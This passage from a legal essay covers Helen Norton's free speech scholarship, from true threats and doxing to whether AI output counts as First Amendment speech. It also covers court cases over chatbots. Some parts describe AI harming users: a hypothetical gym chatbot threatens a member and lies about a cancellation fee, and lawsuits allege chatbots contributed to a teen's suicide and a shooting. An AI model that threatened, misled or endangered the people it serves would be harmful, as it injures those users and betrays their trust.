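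Counterman, by contrast, offered no evidence that Colorado's rule had silenced anyone, although most lower courts had used similar rules for years. Norton didn't think he needed any, because the risk is plausible, but she wanted courts to accept the risk to targets on the same terms. If government can punish a misleading advertisement whatever the seller was thinking, she saw no reason why the First Amendment should forbid a similar rule for threats, when the listener's own speech is at stake. She argued that states should be able to choose such a rule, provided that courts look at context, but she didn't go so far as to say that the Constitution requires it. Colorado's courts did look at context, including the wider conversation, the platform, any history between the two people, and how the audience reacted.

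Norton is right that the majority left out the speech of the people being threatened, though Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, did mention that threats can silence people. The surveys show that threats frighten people into silence, but not that the recklessness rule does. The rule changes the outcome only when the words would terrify a reasonable person and the state can't prove that the speaker recognized the risk. Justice Barrett's dissent said this benefits delusional speakers, devious ones who deny everything, and lucky ones who leave no evidence. No one knows how many targets fall silent because of those speakers, or how many jokers and hotheads speak up because the rule protects them. With so little evidence on either side, Norton's case for letting legislatures decide looks stronger than the case for either rule.

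She also looked for ways to protect targets under the new rule. A man who opens a new account each time a woman blocks him gives a jury good reason to think he knew he was scaring her. Many stalking cases don't depend on threats. If a stranger phones every morning to say "Hello, beautiful", the calls may be frightening because they never stop, whatever he says. In *People v. Crawford* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove recklessness when they rely on repeated contact and not on its content. Norton also worked on the state attorney general's brief in that case. She draws on work on stalking by Genevieve Lakier and Evelyn Douek, who doubt that courts can separate the contact from the content so neatly.

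Tebbe (2025), in *The First Amendment of Fear*, accepted Norton's point that there is speech on both sides and applied it to doxing, the publication of someone's identifying details so that others will harm them. In October 2023 a truck drove around Columbia University displaying the names and faces of students and faculty under the words "Columbia's Leading Antisemites." Those shown had allegedly signed a statement of solidarity with Palestinians in Gaza. Tebbe argued that people who fear for their safety can't really speak freely, so government should at least be free to protect people from systematic fear of violence, though not from criticism.

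Current doctrine makes that difficult. Doxing is usually speech, and unless it fits an unprotected category, courts will probably apply their strictest test to a law against it. Tebbe suggested treating some doxing as a kind of threat, even though the violence would come from third parties. He also had to account for a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court protected civil rights activists who published the names of people breaking a boycott, so he would punish only those who name someone specifically to provoke violence. California's doxing law already requires proof of intent, so it should satisfy *Counterman*. But intent is harder to prove than recklessness, which leaves the target with the problem Norton complained of. Whether the state could punish the truck's operators would depend partly on their intent, which the people whose faces were on the truck would have little way of proving.

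## How AI entered her work

If the law protects speech mainly for its listeners, it isn't obvious why the speaker has to be human. Norton took up this question with Toni Massaro, a law professor at the University of Arizona. They spoke on the technology panel of Northwestern University Law Review's *Free Speech Foundations* symposium in October 2015, and the following April they took their paper to We Robot, a conference on law and robotics. The conference announcement, University of Miami's *Helen Norton and Toni Massaro on ‘Siriously?’*, lists Margot Kaminski as the discussant, the person who comments on a paper after it is presented. Kaminski then co-wrote the sequel with them.

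The talking machines of those years were Siri and Alexa, which could set a timer or read out the weather, but the two articles are mostly about strong AI. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski (2017) defined strong AI in *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0* as hypothetical machines that can actually think. They thought it far from clear that such machines would ever exist, but wanted to see what they could learn about free speech law from the idea.

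### The argument for coverage

The argument starts from the reasons people give for protecting speech, and neither positive nor negative theories require a human speaker. A listener can get from a machine all the benefits that most positive theories point to. A voter who learns from a computer what a ballot measure would do is as well informed as one who learns it from a neighbor. Negative theories rest on distrust of government, and officials who want to hide a scandal have as much reason to censor a machine that reports it as a newspaper that does.

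The exception is the theory that speech deserves protection because people express themselves through it. Under that theory, a machine with no self to express has no claim to protection. Massaro and Norton predicted that as AI speech became more common and more valuable, the theory's defenders would have to say more precisely which speakers count. Ann Bartow, who reviewed the 2017 article for Jotwell, reports that its authors thought strong AI might eventually seem enough like a person to qualify even under this theory.

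They also looked in the case law for a requirement that speakers be human and found little support for one. Corporations have free speech rights, speakers don't need to have feelings, and courts protect cruel and racist speech regardless of how it makes others feel. They didn't think this reasoning would extend to animals, because people build computers to supply information and don't keep animals for that purpose.

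Massaro and Norton (2016), in *Siri-ously?*, concluded that free speech law poses "surprisingly few barriers" to covering AI speech, even if nobody can find a human creator to answer for it. A court that accepted this would still have to decide whether any particular restriction was valid. Both articles argue that the interests of human listeners can justify regulating a machine's speech as well as protecting it. Massaro and Norton were describing the law as it stood, and they called the result counterintuitive and perhaps dangerous. They blamed free speech law for it, not the technology, and hoped it might lead people to rethink the law.

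The argument is easy to misread. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) attributes to the two articles the view that the First Amendment protects AI speech, which leaves out the second step of the argument. The 2017 abstract is partly responsible, since it opens with the statement that the First Amendment "may protect" speech by strong AI and addresses coverage only later.

Bartow's more serious doubt concerned the paper's proposal to limit AI speech by analogy to advertising and to the advice professionals give their clients. Bartow considered commercial speech law already a morass and found no explanation of why courts would do better with AI. A year later, the Supreme Court's decision in *NIFLA* weakened the analogy to professional advice.

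A murder investigation in Arkansas meanwhile raised a more ordinary version of the problem. Prosecutors wanted recordings from the suspect's Amazon Echo, and Amazon objected, arguing in part that Alexa's answers were its own protected speech. The suspect then agreed to release the recordings, so the court never ruled on that theory, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. Massaro told Forbes that there was a protected speaker as long as Alexa could be seen as Amazon. The three co-authors wrote about Alexa for Slate in March 2017. *Does Amazon's Alexa Have Free Speech Rights?* (Low, 2017) reposted an excerpt in which they observed that Alexa doesn't think and that its actions are traceable to its programmers' choices. A modern chatbot's actions are much less traceable in this way.

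### Cheap speech

In *Robotica*, Ronald Collins and David Skover also defended coverage for machine speech. They argued that a robot's lack of intentions is irrelevant as long as the recipient finds its words meaningful and potentially useful. In *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018), Norton agreed about coverage but thought they had said too little about harm. The paper grew out of a talk called "The Dark Side of Utility".

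Robots make speech plentiful and easy to produce. That helps many listeners, but a speaker can also use this speech to flood, deceive or harass them. Norton cited the Russian bots that spread propaganda during the 2016 American election. She also drew on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued that listeners' attention had become scarcer than speech. Censors can bury a message instead of deleting it, and she cited Wu's account of how the Chinese government distracts people from collective action by flooding them with other material.

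Usefulness to listeners is also a hard standard to apply, because listeners want different things. Trolls enjoy a post because it upsets someone else, and some bystanders enjoy hate speech. Norton suspected that people who readily see the value in such speech are often those least likely to suffer from it. These conflicts are a problem for her own approach as well as for Collins and Skover's, because a court that asks what serves listeners has to decide which listeners matter. She usually favors the ones with less power or information, but that doesn't settle every dispute between two strangers online.

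Norton proposed that the First Amendment should let government require truthful disclosure that a message comes from a robot. She reasoned that hiding a robot as the source of a message, like hiding the government as the source, usually helps the speaker at the listener's expense. She allowed exceptions for people such as whistleblowers who reasonably fear retaliation. She cited campaign finance cases as precedent, because the Supreme Court strikes down many restrictions in that area but has repeatedly upheld laws that make contributors and speakers identify themselves.

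The Court has also protected anonymous speech, and in 1995 it struck down an Ohio law against unsigned campaign leaflets. But a robot label needn't name anyone, so it requires the speaker to reveal less than the Ohio law did. Norton's proposal works best for an account that a machine runs by itself. California passed a law of this kind in 2018, against using undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. Her proposal works less well now that people routinely draft their own posts with AI. Requiring all of them to add a label would burden human speakers, and readers would learn little from it about whether a person stood behind the words.

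### "Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution"

Norton's co-author Kaminski returned to the subject before Norton did, arguing with Jones in *Constructing AI Speech* (2024) that it is a mistake to ask whether AI "disrupts" the law. Norton's CV from late 2025 lists a paper in progress on human-centered principles for generative AI and the First Amendment, probably an early version of the essay she posted in November 2026.

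Its abstract, printed in Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026), begins with the assumptions that no human speaker can be identified as the creator of the AI's words or images, and that they still count as speech under the First Amendment. Norton had argued in 2016 for coverage of hypothetical machines, but here she assumes coverage of real ones and works out what would follow. She reaches three conclusions, one each about mental states, commercial speech, and governments that use AI.

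Suppose a gym chain uses a chatbot to answer its members. Dana, a member who wants to cancel, has posted a bad review. The chatbot tells her that if the review stays up, someone will be waiting for her in the parking lot. Nobody at the gym wrote, approved or expected this message.

Under *Counterman*, the state would have to prove that the speaker was at least reckless. Courts have no settled way to decide whether a chatbot consciously disregarded a risk, and the staff knew nothing about the message. If the rule applied, perhaps nobody would be liable, even though Dana would be as frightened as if the manager had written to her. Norton would drop the requirement for AI outputs. She argues that such rules exist to avoid chilling speech and to reflect moral blame, and that neither reason applies to a chatbot. The state could then hold someone responsible, presumably the gym or the developer,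 by showing that a reasonable person would have understood the message as a threat.

Suppose the chatbot also tells Dana that she can cancel for free, when her contract charges $200. Commercial speech law already lets the state forbid misleading claims like this one, whether or not the speaker is human. But if the chatbot accurately tells Dana that a rival gym costs half as much, the same law keeps a legislature from simply banning the answer to protect the gym chain. Norton therefore sees some advantage for users in coverage, because it lets government protect them from serious harm but still guards against regulation that is clumsy or serves officials' own interests.

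Finally, suppose the city licenses the same chatbot for its public gyms. The government speech doctrine would let the city use it to promote exercise without also presenting the opposing view. But if the chatbot told Dana, who works for the city, that she would lose her job unless she stopped criticizing the mayor, Norton would treat the threat much as she treats one from an official, because it interferes with Dana's constitutional rights. Her concern with motive is harder to apply because a chatbot has no recognizable motive for a court to examine. The court would have to consider the motives of the officials who chose and instructed it.

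The conclusion about mental states is the newest of the three and the most open to challenge. Liability might deter the company that runs a chatbot, even though it can't deter the chatbot itself. A developer liable for every false statement about a politician could make its chatbot refuse to discuss corruption at all, and users would lose accurate answers along with false ones. This chilling effect would harm listeners, the people Norton most wants to protect. The objection has little force for threats, since Dana loses nothing if the gym's chatbot is overly careful not to frighten her. But it is strong for libel, and courts would probably need another protection for honest mistakes if they dropped the mental state rule.

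### Is anyone speaking?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and adviser to the Center for AI Safety, rejects the second of Norton's assumptions, at least as it applies to protected speech. He worries about the fate of laws meant to stop AI from helping people build biological weapons or attack computer systems. Such laws have to restrict what AI systems produce, and if those outputs are protected speech, courts will apply their most demanding tests. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that they aren't, because no one with First Amendment rights is communicating.

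Salib reaches this conclusion by elimination. He argues that developers don't speak through a chatbot, because they build it to express almost anything, including ideas they have never considered or would reject. He compares them to parents, who don't speak their children's words. Users don't speak through it either, because they ask it questions to get something other than their own thoughts. A corporation has speech rights only through the people in it, so its ownership of the system doesn't add another speaker. That leaves the AI itself, the possibility Massaro and Norton had raised. Salib answers that the Constitution currently gives speech rights only to humans within the legal and territorial jurisdiction of the United States.

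This last step weakens Norton's position less than it might seem to, because her main argument concerns listeners, and Salib accepts that listeners have an interest. Americans may benefit from hearing a speaker who has no First Amendment rights, such as a foreigner abroad, and Salib would treat AI outputs in much the same way. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected people who wanted to receive communist propaganda from overseas. The American Enterprise Institute's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* relies on that case to argue for protecting chatbot outputs.

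Norton and Salib differ mainly over how hard it should be to regulate what chatbots say. Take a law that forbids chatbots to explain how to make a nerve agent. Salib would apply one of the more lenient tests that courts use when a law burdens speech only indirectly. Norton would say that the state can still win when the First Amendment covers the speech. But outside advertising and a few other areas, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to rules that single out content. A ban on nerve agent recipes might well survive that test, but Salib has reason to worry that a broader safety law would not. Norton's listener-centered approach could help such a law only if courts adopted it for chatbots. She had limited the approach to settings outside public discourse, but the same chatbot may discuss chemistry, a phone bill and an election within an hour.

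Others argue that the lack of a rule requiring a human doesn't mean the law covers machines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* points out that even the famous cases on listeners and corporations involved people deciding what to say. Courts may never have said that a speaker must be human because they never needed to. Alexander Tsesis, who spoke at the same 2015 symposium as Norton, argues in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* that the First Amendment covers only the speech of natural people, even though AI can inform listeners. Some critics add that words are speech only if someone means something by them.

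These objections show that existing law doesn't compel coverage, but Massaro and Norton had claimed only that coverage was possible. The point about meaning is harder to assess. It fits an account of speech as communication between minds, but it doesn't explain why a government that deleted every chatbot answer about police misconduct should trouble readers less than one that deleted newspaper articles on the subject.

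That danger is central to *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), by Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom. Barthold argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as speech is clearly better than letting government decide what answers AI may give. Norton shares some of this distrust, but she thinks states can often regulate outputs to protect users, while Barthold's position leaves them little room to do so. Her 2022 test for distrust, which is whether officials gain by silencing the speaker, helps explain the difference. Officials stand to gain from a ban on answers about police misconduct, so the test gives good reason to strike it down, but it gives little reason to strike down a ban on lying about a cancellation fee.

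### If the speech belongs to a company or a user

Norton's other assumption, that no human speaker can be identified, may be weaker. Salib lists several scholars who reject it. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute a bot's speech to its human creators, and Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think outputs will often be the creators' speech. Cass Sunstein puts more weight on the user, because a law against producing some text with AI restricts the person who wants to produce it.

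If the gym or the developer is the speaker, the mental state rules apply again. Dana's threat then has a speaker that can complain of a chilling effect, and the state has to prove what somebody at the company knew or ignored. The state might still win if hundreds of members had already reported similar messages and the company kept the chatbot running, because that would look reckless. But the first victims would probably have no remedy under those rules, which is the result Norton wants to avoid.

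Treating the user as the speaker makes sense when someone orders a satirical poem and publishes it, but not in Dana's case, because she would then have threatened herself. Who counts as the speaker may therefore have to depend on how the AI is used, and a single rule for all AI output looks unlikely to work.

Norton's other two conclusions hold either way. A claim about a fee can mislead Dana whether the law attributes it to the company or to nobody, and a city that adopts a chatbot's words as its own is still responsible for them.

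### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Orlando faced closely related questions in 2025. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the chatbot, as well as the company's founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

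On May 21 Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but refused to dismiss most of the others. Legal Newsline quotes her as finding that the defendants had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model are speech. According to the Free Speech Center, she said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it.

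Conway therefore left open whether chatbot output is speech covered by the First Amendment, and she never reached whether the Amendment would protect this output against Garcia's claims. She also let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech group FIRE called her First Amendment analysis cursory and noted that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. A defendant in federal court usually can't appeal such a ruling right away, and the parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed it.

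Under Norton's approach, a court could have accepted that the First Amendment covers the output and still allowed Garcia's suit. The question would then be whether the law can protect a 14-year-old user from that output. Such a ruling would be a more useful precedent than Conway's because it would also establish what a state may not do.

Later cases haven't settled the matter. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the ban on First Amendment grounds. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that in September 2026 a judge declined to block the law, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

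Three lawsuits in Florida claim OpenAI is responsible for a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One plaintiff, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all three suits. It argues that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's summary in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the judge treats ChatGPT's answers as speech, the plaintiffs may have to prove that someone at OpenAI knew of the danger or ignored it, unless the court accepts an argument like Norton's.
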